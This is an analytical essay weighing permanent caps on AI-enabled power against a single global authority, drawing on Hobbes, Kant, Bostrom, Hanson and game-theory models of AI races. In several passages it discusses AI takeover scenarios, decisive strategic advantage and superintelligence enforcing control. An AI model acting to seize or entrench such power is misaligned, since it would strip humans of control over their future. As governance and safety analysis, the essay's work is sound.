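# Permanent caps on AI-enabled power: the objection from instability among many powers, and the case for a single global authority

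## What a permanent power cap is, and the objection to it

A permanent power cap is a lasting rule that no actor may hold more than a set share of AI-enabled power, meaning the economic, military and political strength that AI gives to whoever controls it. An actor is any state, company, group or person able to act independently at the highest level. People who favour such a rule mostly have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Whoever controlled it first might no longer need anyone else's labour or consent, and others might be unable to resist. The cap is meant to keep every actor out of that position.

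If nobody may hold most of the power, several independent powers must continue to exist for as long as the rule lasts. Critics expect the powers in such a "capped world" to race one another, fight wars and fail to contain dangerous technologies. Some critics think a single global authority would do better.

### The arithmetic of a ceiling

If each actor can hold at most a fraction *c* of the total, then *n* actors can hold at most *n* × *c* between them. Their shares must add up to 1, so *n* must be at least 1/*c*, rounded up to a whole number. A ceiling of 40% requires at least three actors (1/0.4 = 2.5), a ceiling of 30% at least four, and a ceiling of 1% at least a hundred.

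| Ceiling | Fewest actors | Most that the two largest can hold together | Fewest actors that can hold a majority together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 40% | 3 | 80% | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | 60% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 20% | 6 |
| 1% | 100 | 2% | 51 |

These minimums are numbers of power holders, and they don't determine how equally power is divided. Under a 40% ceiling, three actors might hold 40%, 40% and 20%, but one actor might also hold 40% while sixty others hold 1% each. The second arrangement obeys the rule but looks a good deal like domination by one actor. Alliances are another gap, because two actors who act together can command a majority under a ceiling of 40% or 30%.

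An actor's share of power depends on everyone else's power as well as its own. An actor at a 40% ceiling holds two-thirds as much power as all the others combined, and it may grow only as fast as they do. An actor can even exceed the ceiling without growing. Suppose three actors hold 35, 35 and 30 units of power, and the third loses half of its power in a civil war. The total drops to 85, and each of the other two now holds 41%. A working cap would need some procedure for this (forced sales, transfers, help for the weakened actor), and another for mergers.

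A cap would also need a unit of measurement. The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from the sociologist Max Weber and defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. That ability can't be measured in units that add up to 100%. In practice a rule would have to measure something else, such as AI chips or the quality of models, and an actor with a quarter of the world's chips might have much more or much less than a quarter of the power.

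### Limits on shares and limits on capability

Most formal proposals for restraining AI limit how capable any AI system may become, whoever owns it. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses the same design, including its computing threshold and research restrictions, to examine how governments could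 keep the option of stopping AI development.

Those thresholds are the same for everyone and do not limit how much anyone can own below them, so one country could own every permitted model without crossing either threshold. Conversely, five rival superintelligences, each with a fifth of the world's AI-enabled power, would satisfy a 30% cap but defeat the purpose of the treaty.

OpenAI has also proposed limiting capability. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where to set the first limit, who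 would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Altman and Brockman credit competition between companies with helping to prevent concentration of power.

Neither scheme is permanent. Scher and colleagues want a halt, possibly lasting decades, until development can proceed safely, and OpenAI's limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

### The nearest published proposals

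The philosopher William MacAskill's aim comes closest to that of a cap. *Better Futures* (2025) is his series of essays about improving the long-run future. The closing essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, calls for efforts to stop any single country from becoming hegemonic after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across cognitive work. He includes democracies because even a democratic country could well turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. MacAskill suggests that several countries could build AGI together, or that democracies other than the United States could take a larger part in making advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power. He concedes that some of these steps might feed an international arms race.

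He names no percentage, and although he is the best-known opponent of post-AGI hegemony, he also opposes permanent rules, at least by default. In the same essay, he argues that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, for example after 20 years. One precedent he cites is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and the fact that they were temporary helped to bring in countries other than the United States.

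In mechanism, the nearest proposal is a technical one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip is doing, or block forbidden uses. One application is what they call a balance of power guarantee, an assurance that no state will get too far ahead of the others in AI. They list several ways to provide it:

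- States could cap the inputs to AI development, such as model size or training computation. This is relatively feasible, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more computing power could spend it on improving them faster.
- States could cap the total computing capacity in their data centres. Tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to check this.
- States could cap the measured abilities of their models. That goes more directly to the concern, but it needs tests that a cheating state cannot fool, and a state with more computers could still run more copies.
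- Each bloc could hold a veto over the others' AI, for instance a power to disable many of their chips. Aarne and Petrie do not expect regular use of the veto. Its value is that lagging states could use it to bargain for a slowdown or for access to the technology.
- States could share their leading models, move all frontier development into one joint project, or hold their armed forces at roughly their present size.

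Aarne and Petrie admit that this is "a big ask", since leading states would give up a large advantage. They contrast it with a sovereignty guarantee, under which a state may pull ahead as long as it verifiably refrains from threatening others, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer the guarantee, but lagging states might not, because they would have little leverage left by the time an unforeseen technology threatened them.

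Other writers share the worry about dominance, but their proposals are less like a cap. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a federated arrangement in which societal actors check one another and none monopolises data, computing power or AI capabilities, but it too sets no numerical limit. *Capping AGI profits* argues for government limits on extreme profits from AGI, which would restrict a company's wealth but not a state's army.

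No one appears to have fully specified a permanent cap, with a percentage, a way to measure shares and a means of enforcing it indefinitely. The debate is therefore about many possible caps, and an argument that works against a 1% cap may fail against a 40% one.

### Singletons, polarity and decisive strategic advantage

The alternative that critics have in mind is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

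In other respects it is very broad. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to challenge, and a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose a code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, the remaining people may find it in their interest to join. If the code then spreads to everyone and is detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society, it is a singleton, even though it has no ruler. A singleton need not be intrusive. It might only guarantee security and, like a liberal state, leave a great variety of people to pursue their own ends. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and his case for favouring a good one rests on that ability.

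Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, uses "singleton" only for an AI that rules according to impersonal values, and "World State" to describe an obedient AI taking over the world for its operator. Both are singletons by Bostrom's definition if their supremacy is secure.

Political scientists call an international system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. Writers on AI use "multipolar" more loosely. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a standoff between two powers counts. The looser sense is more useful for the debate over caps, where a multipolar world is one with two or more independent top-level powers.

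A unipolar world falls short of a singleton. The United States in the 1990s, the usual example of a sole great power, could not have disarmed Russia or China. Polarity also corresponds only roughly to ceilings. A 40% ceiling prevents two powers from dividing the world entirely between them, but it allows a split of 40%, 40% and 20%, which a political scientist might well call bipolar.

AI could produce a singleton by giving one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI uses it to develop superintelligence quickly. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army at great speed, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building their own superintelligence. That would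 make it a world government in effect, whatever its founders intended, unless it chose to hand power back. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. They would prefer a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes to control such a project. That arrangement would fix each member's share of power within one body, whereas a cap would keep power divided among several separate bodies.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. An actor with 35% of the world's chips could stay under a 40% cap and still, in principle, gain a decisive advantage by discovering a way to disarm everyone else. Several actors in a capped world might also each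 be able to wreck civilisation, even if none of them could rule it.

### The objection in five premises

No single text argues the whole case against permanent caps. Bostrom's note contributes the idea that some problems may be unsolvable while many independent agencies remain at the top level, but it predates the proposals above and does not discuss caps. The closest recent statement is a forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The post argues that historical balances of power held because no earlier kind of power let its owner rapidly create new kinds. It argues that superhuman AI would, so the rules of the contest would keep changing and whoever struck first might win. The post mainly targets a world in which most people have powerful AI, which is closer to a cap of a tiny fraction of 1% than to one of 40%.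 For a handful of near-equals, it treats only one case as fairly plausible, the United States and China advancing in parallel under nuclear deterrence.

Put together and aimed at caps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A permanent cap keeps several independent powers in being forever. Definition and arithmetic carry most of this premise. What remains is a question of institutional design, because an authority strong enough to hold every actor under the ceiling forever might itself be a singleton.

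2. Independent powers race, fight and fail to contain dangerous technologies. Racing means developing a technology faster and less safely than one would without rivals. Formal models and laboratory experiments bear on racing. For war there are also simulated crises and the historical record of the great powers. Containment depends on the technologies themselves, and especially on whether attack is cheaper than defence.

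3. Permanence makes these risks add up. In the words of the forum post, "if accidents or defections are possible, they will happen eventually." With a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it goes on rising towards certainty. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total never passes about 18%. The evidence that matters is therefore whatever shows how the yearly risk would change over time.

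4. A singleton would remove these risks. The relevant evidence is philosophical argument about which problems come from having many powers and which would outlive them, together with the record of how well states keep the peace inside their own borders.

5. The singleton's own risks are smaller. Here the evidence comes from the history of autocracy, from studies of how power changes people, from work on lock-in (a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse) and from expert judgement. The forum post puts the risk of a very bad outcome under a single human ruler with a loyal superintelligence at 1–10%, and its author stresses how uncertain that figure is.

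If all five premises hold, a permanent cap is worse than a singleton. Someone who accepts the first four but rejects the last has reason to fear a capped world, but no reason yet to prefer a singleton. Under MacAskill's general advice, a cap would lapse unless people renewed it. The third premise would apply to such a cap only if people renewed it every time, but the second would apply for as long as the cap was in force.

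## The philosophical case for a single global authority

The idea that independent powers endanger one another, and that only a common authority can stop this, is centuries older than AI. Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, starts with individuals living without any government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of others. This equality gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each then has reason to fear the other, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep overpowering people until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. Even people with modest ambitions have to do this, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest, and anyone who only defends will eventually lose to those who keep gaining power.

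Hobbes also lists gain and reputation as causes of quarrel, but fear matters most to the debate over caps because it can lead people to fight even when none of them has bad motives. He counts as war any period when everyone knows that fighting may break out, just as a spell of bad weather includes the days when a storm only threatens. Under that threat nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the results. His remedy is "a common Power to keep them all in awe".

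States have no such power above them, and Hobbes grants that their kings stand "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet he does not ask for a world sovereign. He argues that kings protect their subjects' industry by arming against one another, so their subjects escape the misery of individuals who live without law.

That exemption depends on how much damage a war can do. A seventeenth-century kingdom could remain hostile to its neighbours for decades while its farmers went on farming, but the exemption is much weaker when weapons can destroy a whole society in a day. A permanent cap stops frightened actors from growing until nobody else is dangerous, which is what their fear gives them reason to do. But a cap that works also removes part of the reason for fear, because it stops their neighbours from growing without limit.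 How much fear remains depends on whether the actors trust the cap, and therefore on who enforces it.

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), applied the argument to states directly. States without a common law threaten one another merely by living side by side. Standing armies provoke other states to enlarge theirs, without limit, until peace costs more than a short war and someone attacks to be rid of the expense. A large treasury would provoke an early attack too, he adds, if foreigners could easily find out its size. (A power cap would require everybody to find out exactly that.)

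Kant's own remedy has two main parts. States should become republics, in which the citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war must first consent to it. The republics should then form a federation that protects each member's freedom but cannot command any of them. In theory, he thinks, states should go further and submit to public law, as individuals did, in a state of nations that eventually includes everyone. But they refuse, and nobody may force them, because a state already has a lawful order inside its borders, whereas individuals without a government have none. The federation is therefore a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, and Kant admits that it is always in danger of failing.

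In a supplement to the same essay, Kant also argues that laws lose force as the territory under them grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He prefers separate states, even with the threat of war between them, to one power that has absorbed the others.

This last argument depends partly on how far a government can reach, so it may no longer hold with better communications, automated administration and mass surveillance. That wouldn't necessarily help the case for a singleton, because if laws no longer weaken with distance, the despotism could last instead of collapsing into anarchy.

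### Bostrom's four coordination problems

Bostrom widens the argument from war to coordination problems in general, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view and everyone ends up worse off. He names four that may have no solution while "a large number of independent agencies" remain at the top:

- arms races with very destructive weapons, which are costly even if no war follows;
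- a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the racers are competing for;
- extreme inequality, if one state, group or person makes a technological breakthrough and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources;
- evolutionary pressures that lead towards a dreadful world.

The forum post *Singleton* extends the list to nuclear war and pandemics, and makes an exception for the danger of a stable world tyranny.

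The qualification "a large number" matters for caps because a 40% ceiling can leave just three actors at the top, and three parties can sometimes reach an agreement where a hundred could not.

Extreme inequality is also an odd objection to a cap, since a cap is meant to prevent it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than whoever happened to win. That is a reason to have some arrangement in place before the breakthrough, and a cap is one such arrangement. The colonisation race and the evolutionary pressures are harder for a defender of caps to answer, because they could arise even if no actor came close to dominating the others.

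### The selection argument

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, starts by questioning the common assumption that evolution will keep producing good results. Its record so far, which includes consciousness, language and science, may be luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and all of them would look back on a history of success. Even if the trend was reliable in the past, it could still end.

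He then imagines a future with "uploads", human minds scanned from brains in detail and run as software. Uploads can copy themselves, and they can outsource their mental work, starting with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose ground. The process could end in a rich and extremely intelligent economy with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but play, friendship and art disappear because constant drudgery pays better.

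Something this bleak could win because people enjoy these activities thanks to dispositions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that those dispositions will keep helping. Present comfort also depends on slow reproduction, which has allowed economies to grow faster than populations. A population of uploads might double in days. Even if it expanded into space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the elapsed time, while its numbers could grow exponentially. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, leaving no money for hobbies.

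Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as displays of fitness, like the peacock's tail. Many natural displays serve sexual selection, and uploads don't need mates. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would use fewer resources than a display. Some displays, such as macho posturing that leads to gang violence, also have little value in themselves.

He considers two remedies. The first is to stop the ruthless competitors from ever arising. But some people alive today would gladly take the bargain, and nobody can foresee every effect of combining and enhancing minds, so complete prevention would mean freezing society. The second is to change incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind that people value. He thinks private spending would not be enough, because powerful competitors might steal from those who spend, values might drift over the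 generations, and everyone would be tempted to let others pay.

A single country could adopt such taxes, but they would slow its growth, and the same selection would then operate among countries. Suppose two powers begin as equals, and one grows at 3% a year while the other spends more on living well and grows at 2%. After a century the slower power holds 27% of the total, and after five centuries less than 1%. It may foresee this and give up its way of life well before then. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, an authority without outside competitors, can keep rewarding anything other than growth.

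He doesn't consider a cap on shares, which would change the result. Suppose three powers start with a third each under a 40% ceiling, and two grow at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%. After about 71 years, the slow one has fallen to 20% and the fast ones have reached 40% each. From then on, the fast powers may grow only as fast as the slow one, so it keeps its 20% and they lose much of their reason to sacrifice everything for growth.

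If *n* actors can each hold at most a share *c* of the total, any one actor's rivals can hold at most (*n* − 1) × *c* between them, so that actor is sure of at least 1 − (*n* − 1) × *c*. That is 20% for three actors under a 40% ceiling and 10% for four under a 30% ceiling. For five actors under a 30% ceiling, the formula gives a negative number, so the ceiling doesn't guarantee any actor a minimum share.

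So a tight cap with few actors could achieve part of what Bostrom thinks requires a singleton, but it leaves two large problems. In the three-power example, whoever enforces the cap has to restrain two powers that together hold 80% of everything. The cap also protects only the size of the slow power, while selection continues among the people, companies and copied minds inside all three powers.

Bostrom defines "singleton" so broadly that even a stable alliance of leading powers counts as one. If the members of a capped world all adopted the same taxes on outsourcing and could reliably hold one another to them, they would be well on the way to forming a singleton in his sense. "Only a singleton can control evolution" is therefore partly true by definition. The rest of the claim is that the coordination must cover everyone and must last, which is plausible if evolution leads to the bleak scenarios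 by default. Bostrom says nobody knows whether it does. His case rests on thought experiments, and he doesn't estimate how strong the evolutionary pressure would be or how soon it would act.

### Hanson's race for the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson uses a formal model of selection to examine whether a wave of alien colonists could have swept past the Earth and left the surrounding region looking as empty as it does. In the model, space is a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A "seed", a probe able to found a colony, lands at an oasis and builds up resources there. The colony then launches new seeds, most of which perish on the way.

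The colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how many seeds to send, and how fast, how tough and how far-travelling to make them. The number of seeds that survive from one colony is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launching facility, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive. Colonists at the very front make the choices that give the highest average speed while keeping *G* at 1 or more. In fact *G* settles at exactly 1. A lineage with survivors to spare could trade them for speed, by launching earlier or aiming farther, and would pull ahead of the front. The colonies at the front are therefore always the ones with no slack left.

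Several odd predictions follow. However many seeds a frontier colony launches, on average only one survives to found another colony. Making seeds tougher is worth an enormous amount of resources, because with a constant risk per unit of distance, a million seeds that penetrate twice as far are worth a trillion plain ones. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, so they build little that lasts. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks represent resources that take too long for racing colonists to use, possibly including most starlight and most of the mass of stars.

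The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Colonists must differ enough in their values, and be free enough to act on them, for the fastest to come out in front. Technology is the same everywhere and has stopped improving. Nothing travels faster than light, so no one can easily police a frontier that moves at a good fraction of light speed. Most importantly, nobody can own an oasis before reaching it. Hanson lists property rights and other forms of coordination among the topics for later research. Strictly, the model predicts what happens without enforceable claims to unoccupied stars, though Bostrom cites it as a prediction of what happens without a singleton.

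Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retells the story in plain language and estimates at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. He also makes the ending less bleak, because a lineage can leave a tiny fraction of its resources behind without losing much speed. The colonists who stay can develop their oases and resettle empty ones nearby, and conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it is worth. Regions far behind the front would then be "lively and full".

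Colonists with better values could also compete by expanding at almost full speed and waiting until the race is over to build good lives. The race would end because the expansion of the universe leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach. If carrying the instructions for this later stage slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The weak point is that the instructions must survive billions of years of copying and competition.

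A cap alone would do little to stop this race, because shares are relative and three powers could use up the stars at the same pace while each kept its third. The rule would also have to cover stars that nobody has reached yet. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space, which would remove Hanson's central assumption if anyone could enforce the allocation.

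Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how enforcement might work. News of a crime could take millions of years to reach a distant capital, so every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that keeps a decisive strategic advantage within its colony. The AI would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would enforce a short universal code, including rules against wasteful racing, and otherwise leave the colony to govern itself. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would keep to the code. The proposal needs no central government, but its single code would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because nobody anywhere could successfully defy it. Bostrom had himself suggested building obedience to basic laws into every coloniser.

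Hanson's model supplies one of the best-known arguments for a singleton, but he is wary of world government. His blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonisation, because independent colonies, perhaps even a single one, could undo its controls on competition, population and values. Another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, warns that such a government might rot or commit civilisational suicide. He used to find this less urgent because existing forms of government seem too incompetent to last at that scale. He now worries about futarchy, his proposal for a government in which people choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible while pleasing its residents might suppress every rival as humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

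A race to settle the stars would waste some fraction of them, perhaps a small one, but a global authority that permanently banned settlement would waste nearly all of them. The case for a single global authority therefore depends on what kind of authority it is, even for a problem that one seems well suited to solve.

Hanson thinks coordination has to be in place from the moment competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While growth near the Earth is fast, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules, but once growth slows, nobody can catch the colonists at the frontier. The colonisation race is therefore a weak objection to a cap that lasts a century or two, but a much stronger one to a cap that nobody can ever replace.

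### Whether the risk adds up

The same is true of the general claim that a permanent cap makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. To find the chance of at least one catastrophe, add up the yearly risks to get a total *H*. The chance is then very close to 1 − e^(−*H*). A constant 0.1% a year gives *H* = 1 after a thousand years, which is where the 63% comes from. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls smoothly, halving every 50 years, *H* never exceeds about 0.07, and the total over all time is only about 7%. (If it falls in steps, staying level for 50 years at a time, the total is nearer 10%.)

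A falling risk is not always enough, though. The table adds two cases in which it falls and the total still climbs to certainty.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | 100 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | All time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Halves every 50 years | 5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Halves every 50 years, but never goes below 0.001% | 5% | 8% | 66% | 100% |
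| Falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on | 5% | 14% | 32% | 100% |

The critic's premise therefore holds only if the risk stays constant, stops falling at some level above zero, or falls too slowly to keep the total risk below 100%. These cases differ greatly over a thousand years, and a total risk of 100% over all time means little if most of it comes after a million years.

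Uncertainty about how the risk changes over time helps the critic somewhat. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to stay constant or to keep halving should put the chance of catastrophe at 35% over a thousand years and about 54% over all time, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the risk stays constant. But the same formula applies to singletons, so if a world government has a constant yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, that risk adds up too.

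The risk of catastrophe depends as much on the number of actors as on the number of years. Suppose each actor has an independent 0.001% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. With three actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand years is 3%. With a hundred, as under a 1% cap, it is 63%. Forethought applies the same reasoning to billions of galaxies, where even a very small chance that any one star system goes badly wrong makes it statistically inevitable that one will. This argument assumes that a small actor is as dangerous as a large one, which depends on what technologies a small actor can use.

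Several things could lower the yearly risk. Technology may eventually stop changing, as Hanson's model assumes. No new weapons would then upset the balance, and defenders would have time to catch up with the old ones. If some weapon still has no defence, the risk will stop falling before it reaches zero. In the very long run, cosmic expansion will separate groups of galaxies so completely that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Kant's proposed federation could reduce the risk much sooner. It would grow as more states became republics, and each new member would make war less likely.

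The kind of fear Hobbes describes could keep the risk high even if the actors learn from every past mistake, because it comes from the position they are in. Distance could make matters worse. Phil Torres argues in an essay for Nautilus that spreading through space might raise the chance of human annihilation, since a cosmic government could not respond in time to prevent wars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

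The cap itself could also make the risk last longer. Rivalries sometimes end because one side wins or the rivals merge. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, given the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. A permanent cap rules out victory and any merger that would put the new actor over the cap. Any danger from rivalry would therefore have to decline while the rivals remained, through something like Kant's federation or through defences good enough to leave them with little to fear.

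## What formal models say about racing and war under a cap

Permanent rivals will become less dangerous to one another only if they have reasons to hold back. Game theorists study such reasons by treating states or companies as players who each choose whatever serves them best, given what they expect the others to choose. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. None of the models below includes a permanent cap, so applying them means adjusting the quantities a cap would change, such as the number of racers and the size of the prize.

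### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A high *µ* means skill and resources matter more than cutting corners.

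A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins have now become riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore

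1 − *µ*/(*en*)

Here the risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. If enmity among three teams falls to two-thirds, the risk returns to 50%. Capping each power's share below 50% requires at least three powers, which may add racers, but the cap also gives each power less to fear from a rival's success. The number of racers need not match the number of powers, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a count of 72 research programmes aiming at AGI in 37 countries in 2020. If three powers each ran a single project, there would be far fewer racers than that.

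Information usually makes the result worse. The table gives results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams with moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5).

| What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corner-cutting matters a lot (*µ* = 1)** | | | |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| **Capability matters more (*µ* = 4)** | | | |
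| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 12% | 17% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters more and each team knows only its own capability. A team then takes risks only if it knows it is weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Enforcing a cap requires measuring everyone's power, so a capped world is closest to the case in which everyone's capability is known. In that case, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level is only 0.1 when *e* is 1, but reaches the maximum when *e* is 0.1. A cap keeps the leaders level, which makes racing more dangerous unless the cap also reduces enmity by at least the same proportion as it reduces the lead.

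In this model, a success is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so the most a team can lose through a disaster is the value of a success. Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might prefer a disaster to losing to a rival, but they don't consider disasters whose harm far exceeds the value of a success. That case seems more important for superintelligence.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for it. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Four quantities determine what they do:

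- The capability gap Δ is the front-runner's lead, combining computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. Its unit is the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.
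- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has none. They base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

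In this model, a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban, and the assumption that it removes all danger is generous. σ also plays a simpler role in the model than its description suggests. At least one state always succeeds, and σ acts as noise that makes a lead or a burst of speed less decisive.

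If both states behave alike, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 82%.

Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike. Comparing expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. It pauses in response to a pausing rival if

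*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *Q* − 1

and it pauses in response to a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *Q* − 1.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

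They associate Preemption with near-equal states, because a small burst of speed can then decide the contest. Their formulas show a more mixed effect. The next table uses one of their settings, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Front-runner's lead | Its chance of winning if both behave alike | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
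| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 3.9 | never stable |

Equality encourages racing. Two equal states can remain stuck in a race even when each thinks a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as a safe win is good, whereas a front-runner with a big enough lead pauses whatever the laggard does. But a mutual pause is also possible between equal states when they think a catastrophe would be less bad than unequal states would have to think it, because a state that is far behind loses little by gambling. Trust therefore matters more among states that a cap keeps equal than among unequal states.

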